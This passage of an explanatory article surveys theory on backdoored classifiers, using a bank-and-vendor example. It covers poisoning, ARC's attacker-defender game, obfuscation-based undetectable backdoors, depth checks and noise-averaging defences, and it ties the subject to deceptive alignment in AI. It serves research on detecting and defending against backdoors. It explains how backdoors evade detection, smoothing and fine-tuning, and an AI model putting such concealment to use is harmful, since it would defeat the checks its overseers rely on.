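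Eggen and colleagues conclude that such backdoor channels exist in every trained network and that an attacker only has to identify them. If so, comparing a network with honest training can at most show that someone has amplified a channel. In the case that started at 96%, there was very little room for amplification.

### When only the data come from outside

An attacker who only contributes training data has much less control. Suppose the bank trains its own classifier with its own code and buys some of the past applications from Snoogle. The natural reference is training the same learner on the same data without the poisoned examples. The bank can do this only if it knows which examples are poisoned, in which case it has little need for a detector.

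Manoj and Blum (2021) study this kind of attack in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their learner picks a classifier that makes as few errors as possible on the training set, and they assume that some available classifier labels every input correctly. The attacker adds examples with a harmless mark and a wrong label. The attack succeeds if the learned classifier mislabels most marked inputs of the chosen class, relative to their true labels. They do not require that the poisoned classifier be indistinguishable from one trained on clean data.

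Whether an attack can succeed depends on a quantity called memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier could label in any way while staying correct on the ordinary data. Suppose the bank's form has a field that every past applicant left blank, and the classifier adds up a weighted score over the fields. The weight on the blank field affects no ordinary decision, so the clean data don't determine it. Snoogle can supply a few examples in which the field contains a 1 and a bad applicant got the loan, and the learner will set the weight to fit them. The number of examples Snoogle needs does not grow with the size of the clean data, so they may be a tiny share of the training data. If the capacity is zero, a backdoor of this kind is impossible.

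In the example, the poisoned classifier makes no errors on the clean data, so a learner that only minimises errors could have chosen it from the clean data alone. Using "the same learner on clean data" as the reference therefore excludes the backdoor only if we also specify how the learner chooses among classifiers that fit the data equally well.

Manoj and Blum use the true labels as the standard, so they can sometimes detect poisoning without a clean model to compare with. Adversarial training requires a classifier to give the right label after any permitted change to the input. If adding the mark is a permitted change, a bad application must get "refuse" with or without it, but in Snoogle's examples the marked ones are labelled "approve". With enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier can fit the whole training set under this requirement, and that failure reveals the poison. This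 assumes that a perfect classifier exists and would still be right after every permitted change. Real loan data contain honest mistakes and unlucky borrowers, so a bank would see some failures to fit even if nobody had poisoned the data.

The table lists these references together with those of the earlier white-box constructions.

| Honest reference | Source | Who could produce samples | What passes as honest | Proof that the backdoor is hidden |
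|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on top of random features | Goldwasser and colleagues | Anyone with the recipe and data | Random layers that look normal to every efficient test | Yes, if lattice problems (cosine units) or planted clique (ReLU units) are hard |
| Training with a frozen random first layer | Bogdanov and colleagues | Anyone with the recipe and data | Layers with natural keys that nobody can find | Yes, even against unlimited detectors, if inputs far outnumber first-layer units |
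| Any training, then obfuscation | Kalavasis and colleagues | Nobody yet, at useful sizes | Whatever an obfuscated circuit can conceal | Yes, if obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| A trained network plus normal noise | Choudhary and colleagues | Anyone who has the original weights | Noise that ordinary training would not add | Yes, if Sparse PCA is hard and the signal is weak, which it was not in the experiments |
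| Ordinary training, distribution unknown | Eggen and colleagues | Anyone able to train clean networks | High variance along directions that separate classes | No, only a conjecture |
| The same learner on unpoisoned data | Natural choice for data poisoning; Manoj and Blum use the true labels instead | Anyone who knows which examples are clean | Any treatment of inputs unlike the ordinary data | None claimed |

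## Can a defender recognise the trigger when it arrives?

All the references so far are for judging a whole network before the bank uses it. The bank could instead check each application as it arrives to see whether it sets off a backdoor. If this check were reliable, the bank could use a network of unknown origin and pass the suspicious applications to a human.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game between an attacker and a defender. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley. In the bank's terms, suppose Snoogle has already trained a loan classifier f when a random applicant offers money to have one decision reversed. Snoogle replaces f with a function f* that decides this application the other way and nearly all others as before. The formal game has four steps:

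1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D over inputs and an original function f. The function must come from an agreed class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all networks of one architecture.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must satisfy f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
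4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with x*. The defender must say which.

The defender also gets a complete description of the function and as many random inputs from D as the method needs. The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the defender cannot win by looking at the input alone. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

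This definition compares f* with f, which the attacker picks, so it needs no training algorithm as a reference. If the coin flip selects f*, the defender never sees f.

### Why the 2022 impossibility results do not apply

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this task dynamic detection, as opposed to static detection, in which the defender judges a model without reference to any particular input. The white-box theorem of 2022 concerns static detection, so it does not cover a defender who also has a triggering input.

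The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is the clearest case. A bank that has found the signature checker in its network still cannot activate the backdoor, but it can run the checker on incoming applications and recognise a doctored one by its valid signature.

With the random-feature backdoor, a doctored application has the key added to it. The hardness proof in the 2022 theorem does not cover a detector that has a doctored application, so it leaves open whether the bank could extract the key.

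### Why chance has to pick the trigger

If Snoogle could choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that agree on almost all applications and use as the trigger an application on which they disagree. Either function could then be the original, so nothing would distinguish f from f*. ARC points out that the defender could therefore do no better than chance in general.

The trigger must be random, and the attacker must commit to f before seeing it. Christiano and colleagues show that randomness alone is not enough, using a class of very simple functions that each return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. For example, each function could be a loan classifier that approves exactly one of 2ⁿ equally likely applications.

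In the proper order, Snoogle first picks f, which approves only one application, a. The random trigger x* is almost certainly a different application, so f refuses it. To reverse that decision, Snoogle has to pick the one classifier in the class that approves x*, which approves nothing else. The bank can then easily detect the trigger by flagging every application the classifier approves, because an honest classifier would approve a random application with probability only 1/2ⁿ.

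Now suppose Snoogle sees x* before choosing f. It picks an f that approves only x*, and an f* that approves only some other random application. The two functions differ on only two inputs, so f* is allowed whenever ε is at least 2/2ⁿ. In either case the bank sees a classifier that approves one random application, along with an unrelated application that the classifier refuses. (If the random choices coincide, Snoogle can adjust f to keep the match exact.) The two cases have identical distributions, so no method wins more than half the time. Snoogle has removed an existing backdoor from f, which the bank cannot distinguish from inserting a new one.

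A random trigger is realistic if Snoogle must serve whichever applicant turns up, but not if it looks for an applicant whose case is easy to hide. Assuming a random trigger also excludes the signature backdoor that Snoogle sells, because the doctored applications carry valid signatures and ordinary ones practically never do. A bank could recognise those applications by other means, but a theorem about random triggers gives no guarantee for them. ARC treats the random draw as a simple stand-in for a harder case, in which training produces the trigger without any attacker.

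### How much the defender can achieve

Whether a defender can recognise the trigger depends on how flexible the class F is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class produces that assignment. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The class of classifiers that approve everyone whose income is above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. It shatters any single applicant, meaning that it allows either decision, because the threshold can be below or above that person's income. It cannot shatter two applicants, because no threshold approves the poorer and refuses the richer. A VC dimension of 100 means that there are 100 applicants on whom the class allows every combination of decisions.

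Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues gives the best confidence that any defender can reach:

best confidence = max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor", and 1/2 is the defender's chance of winning by guessing. The proof shows that if d is the VC dimension, the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can limit every method to a probability of at most the larger of 1/2 and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. So the defender can win almost always if, and only if, ε is small compared with 1/d.

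The theorem puts no limit on the defender's computing time, and the learning method in its proof takes exponential time. Hilton (2024) says in a short talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, that such defenders are still worth studying because a slow theoretical algorithm sometimes has a fast approximation.

### The defence: relearn the function and vote

The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′. If the defender knew the original function's output on x′, they could compare it with f′(x′) and conclude that f′ is backdoored if the two outputs are opposite and honest if they match. The defender doesn't have the original function, but f′ agrees with it almost everywhere, so they can use f′ to label training examples.

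The defender draws m − 1 random inputs from D, labels them with f′, and predicts the label of x′ from these examples alone. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that some prediction method errs on a random input with probability at most d/m. The defender repeats the prediction many times with fresh samples and declares x′ a trigger if most predictions differ from f′(x′).

Larger samples make each prediction more accurate, but they are also more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f, and which therefore has the wrong label. Christiano and colleagues set the sample size m just above 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains such an input.

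If f′ is honest, a false alarm can occur only because the predictions are bad at x′. More votes do not prevent this, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample. But the average error is at most d/m, so the inputs on which at least half of the predictions are wrong make up at most 2d/m of the distribution. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 2d/m.

If f′ is backdoored, predictions can fail for two reasons:

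- A sample may contain a wrong label. This affects at most a fifth of the samples on average. The samples are independent, so with r votes the chance that a quarter or more are affected is at most exp(−r/200).
- A prediction may fail even with correct labels. The inputs on which this happens to at least a quarter of the predictions make up at most 4d/m of the distribution.

If neither share reaches a quarter, the majority correctly predicts f(x*), and the defender recognises the trigger. The proof needs a random trigger for the second point. An attacker who could choose x* would choose one of the few inputs on which relearning fails, but a random draw selects one of these inputs with probability at most 4d/m. Averaging the two cases gives a failure probability of about 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

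The voting idea comes from research on poisoned training data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who may replace a fraction η of the training examples to change the decision on one particular input, such as a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's data. The paper's learner splits n examples into about 7ηn groups, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. The attacker can replace only ηn examples, so they can corrupt at most about a seventh of the voters. The paper proves that this learner's error is at most a constant times dη. It also proves that, for the worst distribution, every learner's error is at least a smaller constant times dη, with this lower bound capped at 1%.

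Their learner must divide a fixed set of examples, some of them poisoned. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender can keep producing new examples by using the suspect function to label them.

Judging one input is also easier than reconstructing the whole rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko studies the harder task and gives the defender labelled examples of triggers. In one experiment, he obtained them with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. The backdoor activated only if a text contained all of k secret strings. With these examples, the defender needed about three times as many as with perfect labels for k from 3 to 8, and at k = 10 most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The voting defence needs no known triggers. It also applies even if an attacker could not have installed f* through poisoned data, since the attacker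 in the game may write the function directly.

### A worked example

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoored classifier differs from the original on at most one application in 100,000, so ε = 10⁻⁵. The defender uses samples of about 20,000 applications. The bound on false alarms is 2 × 100/20,000, or 1%, and the bound on missed triggers is 2%, so the two average 1.5%. With r = 2,000 votes, the extra term exp(−r/200) is below 0.01%.

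The bank would need 40 million applications to make up two thousand independent samples of 20,000, although it wouldn't need to know the correct decisions for them. As with tests of whole models, most alarms would be false if triggers are rare, because a false-alarm rate of 1% means 100 alarms in 10,000 honest applications.

When ε is 10⁻², the two classifiers may differ on one application in a hundred. The defender can then use samples of only about 20, far too few for a class with VC dimension 100. The guarantee 1 − 15dε becomes 1 − 15 = −14, so the bound is useless. A better proof would not help much, because the matching attack limits every defender to 50.5% when the attacker may choose the distribution.

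### The matching attack

The attacker takes d inputs that the class shatters and picks one, s, to be the common input. Each of the other d − 1 inputs gets probability ε, and s gets the rest. If (d − 1)ε exceeds 1, the attacker instead splits the probability equally among the d − 1 inputs. For the bank, s might be a standard application and the others 99 rare kinds. The attacker sets f(s) = 0 and tosses a coin for the label of each rare input. Because the class shatters the d inputs, it contains a function with exactly these labels.

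If the random trigger is a rare input, the attacker reverses its label and changes nothing else. The rules allow this because f* differs from f only on an input of probability at most ε. Reversing a fair coin toss gives another fair coin toss, so f* looks exactly like a function whose labels all came from honest tosses. The other inputs' labels are independent of the trigger's, so they can't show whether that label was reversed. Relearning and every other method therefore fail to recognise the trigger.

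If the trigger is s, the attacker gives up and the defender wins. The defender should therefore accept whenever the suspect input is s, and can only guess otherwise. The rare inputs have total probability (d − 1)ε, so the defender loses with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2. At d = 100 and ε = 10⁻², this bound is 49.5%. At ε = 10⁻⁵ it is about 0.05%, so the defender's best possible failure rate against the worst attacker lies between 0.05% and 1.5%.

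The attacker in this proof picks the distribution as well as the function, so the defence may do much better than the worst case on the applications a particular bank receives.

### What this means for a real network

Neural networks have VC dimensions far larger than 100. For networks built from piecewise linear units such as ReLU, with W weights and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) places the VC dimension between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. A network with a million weights and ten layers would have a VC dimension of roughly 10⁸ if the constants were about 1. The 1.5% guarantee would then require an ε of about 10⁻¹¹, and the bank would need a fresh sample of 20 billion applications for every vote.

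The condition on ε is easy to meet for some backdoors. The checksum backdoor of 2022 responds to only about one input in 2²⁰⁴⁸, so a sample would practically never contain wrong labels. The main obstacle is the number of applications needed. ARC acknowledges that VC bounds for neural networks are notoriously weak, but adds that learning often works much better in practice than these bounds suggest, and the defence would benefit from this because it relies on learning. This is plausible when relearning from a modest sample gives an accurate copy. Even then, the bank would have to measure how often the copies disagree with its network on ordinary applications, since each disagreement could cause a false alarm.

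### Averaging over nearby functions

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe a second defence that does not relearn the function from samples. The defender starts with a prior P, which assigns a probability to every function h in the class, and then favours functions close to f′:

Q(h) ∝ P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|)

Here |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which h and f′ disagree. The number m, which no longer stands for a sample size, controls how fast the probability falls as this fraction grows. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution. The defender draws a single h from Q and declares x′ a trigger if h(x′) differs from f′(x′).

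The neighbourhood has to be small enough that most functions in it agree with the original on most inputs, but large enough that centring it on f* instead of f makes little difference. The paper proves that moving the centre multiplies the probability of any h by at most exp(2mε), which is e², or about 7.4, when m = 1/ε. If functions drawn around f mislabel x* with probability 0.1%, functions drawn around f* mislabel it with probability at most 0.74%, even though the attacker knew x* when building f*. The trigger must still be random relative to f, because functions near f may be wrong about a few inputs.

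With a suitable prior, the failure probability is at most a constant times dε log(1/(dε)). This bound is worse than the voting defence's by a logarithmic factor, which is about 7 when dε is 0.001. The extra factor arises because Q always leaves some weight on functions other than f′. A function that disagrees with f′ on a fraction 1/m of inputs still keeps 37% of its prior weight, relative to f′. Christiano and colleagues prove that no choice of prior removes the logarithm from this argument.

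They nevertheless consider this approach more promising for real backdoors. It needs one draw instead of many rounds of relearning, and the defender might approximate that draw by making small random changes to the suspect network's weights. The theorem does not cover this approximation, and the paper does not test it. For the exact version, the defender can at least check the case at hand by measuring how often functions drawn from Q disagree with f′ on ordinary inputs. If they rarely disagree and mε is small, functions drawn around the unseen original would also rarely disagree with that original.

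## What changes when the defender must work fast?

The voting defence relies on a prediction method that takes exponential time, so a bank could not finish checking even one application with it. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a fast defender can do. They call a class F efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every

ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ)

some method wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Here n is the number of bits in an input.

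Hardly any class would qualify without this limit on ε, because even a defender with unlimited time fails once ε reaches about 1/d, where d is the VC dimension.

With the limit in place, the defence can fail only for lack of time. The definition assumes that each function in F has a description of polynomial length, say R bits, so F contains at most 2ᴿ functions. Shattering d inputs requires 2ᵈ functions, so d cannot exceed R. Once ε is far below 1/R, a defender with unlimited time almost always wins.

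### Fast learning gives fast defence

A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, return a program that matches that function on almost all inputs. The algorithm must do this for every distribution of inputs and any accuracy the user chooses. Income thresholds are easy to learn, because the algorithm can place its threshold between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one.

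The voting defence needs only some way of predicting a label from examples, so a fast learner can replace the slow prediction method. Corollary 5.2 therefore states that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. If the bank wants to win 99% of the time, the proof uses 922 votes and a learner that errs on at most one input in 1,200, except in at most one attempt in 1,200. Bad predictions and wrong labels each add at most half a percentage point to the chance of losing.

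As before, at most a fifth of the samples may contain a wrong label, so the more examples the learner needs, the smaller ε must be. If each vote takes 100,000 applications, f and f* may differ on at most one application in 500,000.

### A class that is easy to defend and hard to learn

The converse of the corollary is false, at least in the random oracle model, an idealised setting in which every program can read the same enormous table of coin tosses. For Theorem 5.3, Christiano and colleagues give each function its own n-bit key K. On input x, the function returns the coin toss stored under (K, x).

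With n = 20 there are about a million functions and a million inputs. If the inputs are equally likely, any two of these functions almost certainly disagree on 49% to 51% of inputs. Snoogle therefore has no second function close enough to f to serve as f*, so the defender wins by accepting everything.

Learning is much harder. About 40 labelled examples would normally be enough to identify one key among a million, but they contain no hint of where to look, so a learner has to try the keys one by one. That takes about 2ⁿ steps, and by the theorem, 1.5ⁿ steps are not enough.

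The defender wins in this example only because the attacker has no legal move, which the paper admits is unsatisfying. The revised example gives every function an exception, a single input with its own fixed answer. Snoogle can now always keep the key and make the trigger the exception. But the function's description states the exception, so the defender only has to check whether the incoming application matches it. If all inputs are equally likely, an honest application matches it with probability 1/2ⁿ. The functions remain as hard to learn as before.

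Both versions need the table of coin tosses, and a real program that contained it would be exponentially large. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table if one-way functions exist. Such a function computes its answers from a short key, and no efficient test can distinguish its answers from coin tosses without the key. The proof does not directly apply to this replacement, because two different keys might give nearly the same function, and Snoogle could then switch between them.

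### A key with one hole in it

Pseudorandom functions also give the attacker a way to win. Theorem 5.5 concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size. These are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that can carry out any efficient computation on n bits, including a neural network's. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no polynomial-time defender wins noticeably more than half the time against this class, even when f* differs from f on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

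The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Whoever has the key K can derive a punctured key, which computes the function on every input except one chosen point x*. Someone who has only the punctured key cannot efficiently tell the function's value at x* from a coin toss.

This can be done with a construction that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published in 1986. The key is a random seed at the top of a tree. A pseudorandom generator stretches it into two new seeds, one for inputs that begin with 0 and one for inputs that begin with 1. The same step repeats for each further bit until every input has its own value. To puncture a three-bit function at 101, the owner releases only the seeds for the branches 0, 11 and 100. These seeds produce the other seven values but don't help anyone find the value at 101, because the two halves of the generator's output look independent. For n-bit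 inputs, the punctured key is n seeds.

### From an honest pair to a backdoored one

Snoogle makes all inputs equally likely, draws a random key K, and writes a circuit C that computes the pseudorandom function with that key. Its original function f is the obfuscated version of C. After the trigger x* is drawn, Snoogle writes a second program. This program uses the punctured key on every input except x*, where it returns a stored bit, the opposite of C(x*). The backdoored function f* is the obfuscated version of this second program.

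To show that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart, the proof introduces a go-between, f̃. It is built exactly like f* but stores the correct bit C(x*), so it agrees with f everywhere. The proof then connects the honest pair to the backdoored one in three steps:

(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*)

1. The pairs (f, x) and (f, x*) have exactly the same distribution, because x and x* are both random draws that do not depend on f. This step needs no assumption.
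2. The functions f and f̃ give the same answer on every input. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore hides which of the two programs Snoogle started from, even from a defender who knows x*.
3. The programs behind f̃ and f* differ in one stored bit. Suppose a defender could tell them apart. Anyone with the punctured key and a mystery bit, which is either C(x*) or a coin toss, could then store that bit in the program, obfuscate the result and ask the defender. A coin toss is wrong only half the time, so this test would have half the defender's advantage, which is still enough to contradict puncturability. The step also requires the obfuscator itself to run in polynomial time.

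The defender's advantage over the whole chain is at most the sum of the advantages at the three steps, so it is negligible. By contrast, the statistical theorem implies that a defender with unlimited time loses with probability below 10⁻²⁵ if the inputs have 128 bits and a trillion bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class.

The theorem does not show that Snoogle could do this to a useful loan classifier. The theorem's f approves about half of all applications, seemingly at random, and the proof depends on that. If the bank could predict f(x*) from the model's other decisions, it would notice the reversed one. By Corollary 5.2, any class that defeats all fast defenders must be hard to learn. But if a useful classifier settled borderline cases with pseudorandom bits, Snoogle could reverse one of those decisions.

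Obfuscation is unnecessary when the bank can only query the model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) considers a defender who wants to repair a suspect model and proves that, when the functions have no structure, querying the model is no better than relearning from random examples. The proof leaves open whether reading the model's description would help, but Theorem 5.5 gives a class of functions for which it does not help a fast defender recognise the trigger.

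### A defender who knows how the model was made

If the bank had the unpunctured key K, it could win every time by computing C(x′) for the incoming application and comparing the result with the model's answer. f* disagrees with C on the trigger, while f never does. Seeing the program before obfuscation would also be enough, since x* is visible in it. In his talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton concludes that the theorem might not apply to a defender who sees how a model was made. He suggests inspecting the training data and watching the model during training to catch the backdoor being inserted.

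The attacker in Theorem 5.5 must also be able to write the function directly, which the label-poisoning attacker Kaneko studied cannot do. Kaneko ran three published poisoning attacks on language models, using a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words as the triggers. The poisoned models distinguished triggers from other texts with 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, respectively, and a defender with labelled triggers reconstructed the rule with 84%, 80% and 88% accuracy.

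### Counting questions in a decision tree

For some classes the defender can do far better than relearning. A decision tree asks one yes/no question at a time, and each answer determines the next question, until the tree reaches a leaf that contains a decision. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. Theorem 6.1 covers trees with at most s leaves, on inputs whose bits are independent fair coin tosses. The defender counts how many different questions the tree asks about the incoming application. If the count is k, the defender rejects when

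2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s

The number 2⁻ᵏ is the share of all applications that reach the same leaf, so the rule rejects any application whose leaf is unusually deep and therefore rarely reached.

Suppose the bank's form has 40 yes/no questions, trees may have up to 32 leaves, and δ is 1/64. The defender then rejects whenever the tree checks 11 or more answers. The theorem requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is 2⁻²², so let ε be 2⁻²³, or about one application in 8 million.

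In Snoogle's original tree, the first question is whether the applicant has a steady income. The next question is about debts if they do, and about a guarantor if they don't. The random applicant who wants a decision reversed has neither an income nor a guarantor. To approve this person and almost nobody else, Snoogle adds 21 more questions at the leaf for such applicants and approves only those who answer all of them as this person did.

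| Applicants | Share | Original tree | Backdoored tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no debts | 1/4 | Approve after 2 questions | Approve after 2 questions |
| Income, debts | 1/4 | Refuse after 2 | Refuse after 2 |
| No income, guarantor | 1/4 | Approve after 2 | Approve after 2 |
| No income, no guarantor, some further answer differs from the trigger's | Almost 1/4 | Refuse after 2 | Refuse after 3 to 23 |
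| No income, no guarantor, all 21 further answers match | 2⁻²³ | Refuse after 2 | Approve after 23 |

The backdoored tree has 25 leaves, which is within the limit, but it asks 23 questions about the trigger, so the defender rejects.

Snoogle might try to disguise the exception by reordering the questions or by starting from a tree that already has deep leaves. Suppose f reaches its decision on x* after j questions, and f* after k. Every application with the same answers as x* to all of these questions gets opposite decisions from f and f*. Such applications make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total, and Snoogle may change the decision on at most 2⁻²³ of the total, so j + k is at least 23.

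A random application rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original tree. Each leaf at depth 11 or more receives at most one application in 2,048, and there are at most 32 leaves, so together they receive at most one in 64. Therefore, with probability at least 63/64, j is at most 10, which means k is at least 13 and the defender rejects. The same calculation limits false alarms to one in 64. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an application that f already sends to a deep leaf and make f* send it to a shallow leaf.

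The proof assumes that the answers are independent, but on a real form they are not. Many applicants are unemployed and many have a company pension, but few fit both descriptions. If f reached its decision on x* through the first answer and f* through the second, both paths could be short and common even though the two trees disagreed on very few people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other distributions, and for other functions that are constant on large pieces of the input space, but do not prove it.

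Relearning would also protect decision trees, but more slowly than the depth check. Fast algorithms can learn decision trees under the same uniform distribution if the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled, and a defender who has the tree can label any input. Christiano and colleagues did not know of a fast algorithm that learns them from random examples alone. Relearning evaluates the tree many times, whereas the depth check evaluates it once and uses no sample applications.

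### A formula whose gates all look ordinary

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the model computed its answer. Relearning uses the suspect model only as a source of labels, so it fails when the class is too hard to learn. A mechanistic defence can work on such a class, as the check for an exceptional input did, but only if the exception is visible in the computation.

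Thomas Read found an example in which the most obvious mark is missing. A Boolean formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate. A naive defender could record which combination of 0s and 1s arrives at each gate and raise an alarm if a combination is rare on random inputs. Write ab for "a and b", and ∨ for "or". With four input bits, Read's formulas are

f = x₄x₃

f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

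Multiplying out f* gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, so the two formulas differ only on the input 1110. With n bits, they likewise differ only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1.

The longer formula passes a running value from stage to stage. At stage k, this value is 1 if xₖ is 1 and either the last bit or the previous running value is 1. The last bit is 1 on half of all inputs, and the running value then equals xₖ, so every gate receives every possible combination of input values on at least an eighth of random inputs. On the trigger, the last bit is 0, and the running value stays at 1 only because every earlier bit is 1. Each gate still receives a combination that is common on random inputs, so the naive defender finds nothing.

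Comparing distant parts of the formula would expose the trick, because at stage 20 the running value is 1 while the last bit is 0 on only about one input in two million. But the defender would have to know which parts to compare. Read's example suggests rewriting the formula first, since the multiplied-out version contains the term x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁, which is 1 on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. But multiplying out can make other formulas exponentially longer, and for general circuits Theorem 5.5 implies that no fast rewriting method always reveals the exception.

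### Shallow circuits and the work since 2024

Nobody seems to know whether an attacker can hide a backdoor in a formula as effectively as in a general circuit. Christiano and colleagues ask whether circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, which compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, are efficiently defendable. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. For a million input bits, logarithmic depth would be some fixed multiple of 20.

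If discrete cube roots are hard to compute, a fast defender cannot rely on relearning these circuits, because Kearns and Valiant showed that no fast algorithm could then learn them. Computing a discrete cube root means recovering x from the remainder of x³ after division by N, where N is the product of two large unknown primes. Some versions of RSA encryption depend on this being hard. If the circuits were still efficiently defendable, they would be the first natural class known to be efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues consider finding such a class a central challenge. The proof of Theorem 5.5 does not show whether the circuits are efficiently defendable, because it does not ensure that the obfuscated circuits are shallow.

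The Alignment Research Center had not announced an answer in the posts listed on its website in November 2026. *MAD Agenda*, a set of informal notes from outside the center, tries a strategy for the game in which the defender flags an input when most functions close to the suspect one give a different output there. The notes also give a small counterexample, a class of four functions in which each function has two close neighbours and agrees with at least one of them on every input. If the function's own vote counts, it always wins by at least two to one, so the defender never flags anything, although the attacker can replace any function with a neighbour.

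The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved from this game towards watching models as they train. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record each new structure as training adds it to the network, and use these records to estimate how often the finished model will behave catastrophically. A general mechanistic defence would recognise when a model produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons. That work is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

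The plan assumes that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it. Obfuscated circuits violate this assumption when the defender sees only the finished circuit, because Snoogle can write f* quickly but no outsider can find the exception quickly. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director thinks the assumption is less likely than not to hold for trained networks, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

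## Can a backdoor be neutralised without being detected?

Every defence so far involves judging either a network or an incoming application. The bank could instead clean every network it buys in the same way, without first checking for a backdoor. A co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, compares this to washing one's hands. People don't look for germs first, because washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

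### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a procedure of this kind, which they call immunisation. When an application arrives, the bank makes several copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and averages the outputs. If Snoogle's trigger depends on the exact low-order digits of the requested sum, the noise removes it from most of the copies.

Let σ be the radius over which the bank averages. The averaged network gives nearly the same output on any two inputs that lie much closer together than σ. This holds however maliciously Snoogle built the network, because the two averages cover almost the same neighbourhood. The averaged network is also about as accurate as the original, apart from an extra error that grows with σ. This second guarantee requires the true labels and the input distribution to be smooth, which roughly means that neither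 changes much over a distance of σ.

Whether an applicant will repay hardly depends on the last four digits of the requested sum, so averaging the network's output over those digits should barely reduce its accuracy. But if the correct decision is to refuse every loan above $50,000, averaging will blur the decisions near that limit. The bank can test the smoothness assumption by measuring the averaged network's accuracy on its own held-out applications.

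Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, the notes of an MIT lecture, give a more exact version for classifiers, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the noisy copies vote on the label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies votes for the winner, no change to the input shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ = 1, a majority of 99% gives a radius of 2.33, and a majority of 60% gives only 0.25. More noise widens the radius for a given majority, but it also tends to shrink the majority.

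The guarantee holds only within the radius, and Snoogle can design the backdoor with that limit in mind. In the basic signature backdoor, noise that damages one bit of the signature makes the check fail. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code, which allows a program to recover a message from a damaged copy, would let the backdoor survive the noise. If the bank then adds more noise, the network may become useless on honest applications too.

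Noise cannot neutralise the random-feature backdoor without obscuring most of what the network has learned. The key in the earlier example had a length of 20, and the noise would have to be strong enough to cover it. But in that kind of network, the features of two inputs only half a unit apart are almost uncorrelated.

A small trigger can also defeat the averaging. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, describes an attacker who wants a wrong decision on one particular application and corrupts the network's answers on everything near it. The noisy copies then agree on the wrong answer, so the averaged network is stable there but still wrong. When applications have many input coordinates, this neighbourhood can be a negligible share of all applications, so the bank's accuracy test would not reveal the corruption.

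### Why further training may not help

The bank could instead try to disrupt the backdoor by fine-tuning the network on its own data. Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would alter the error on the training examples. The bank's examples contain no valid signatures, so Snoogle's signature checker always outputs "no" on them. If the checker ends in a threshold or ReLU unit, tiny changes to its weights don't affect that output, so fine-tuning updates the rest of the network but leaves the checker unchanged.

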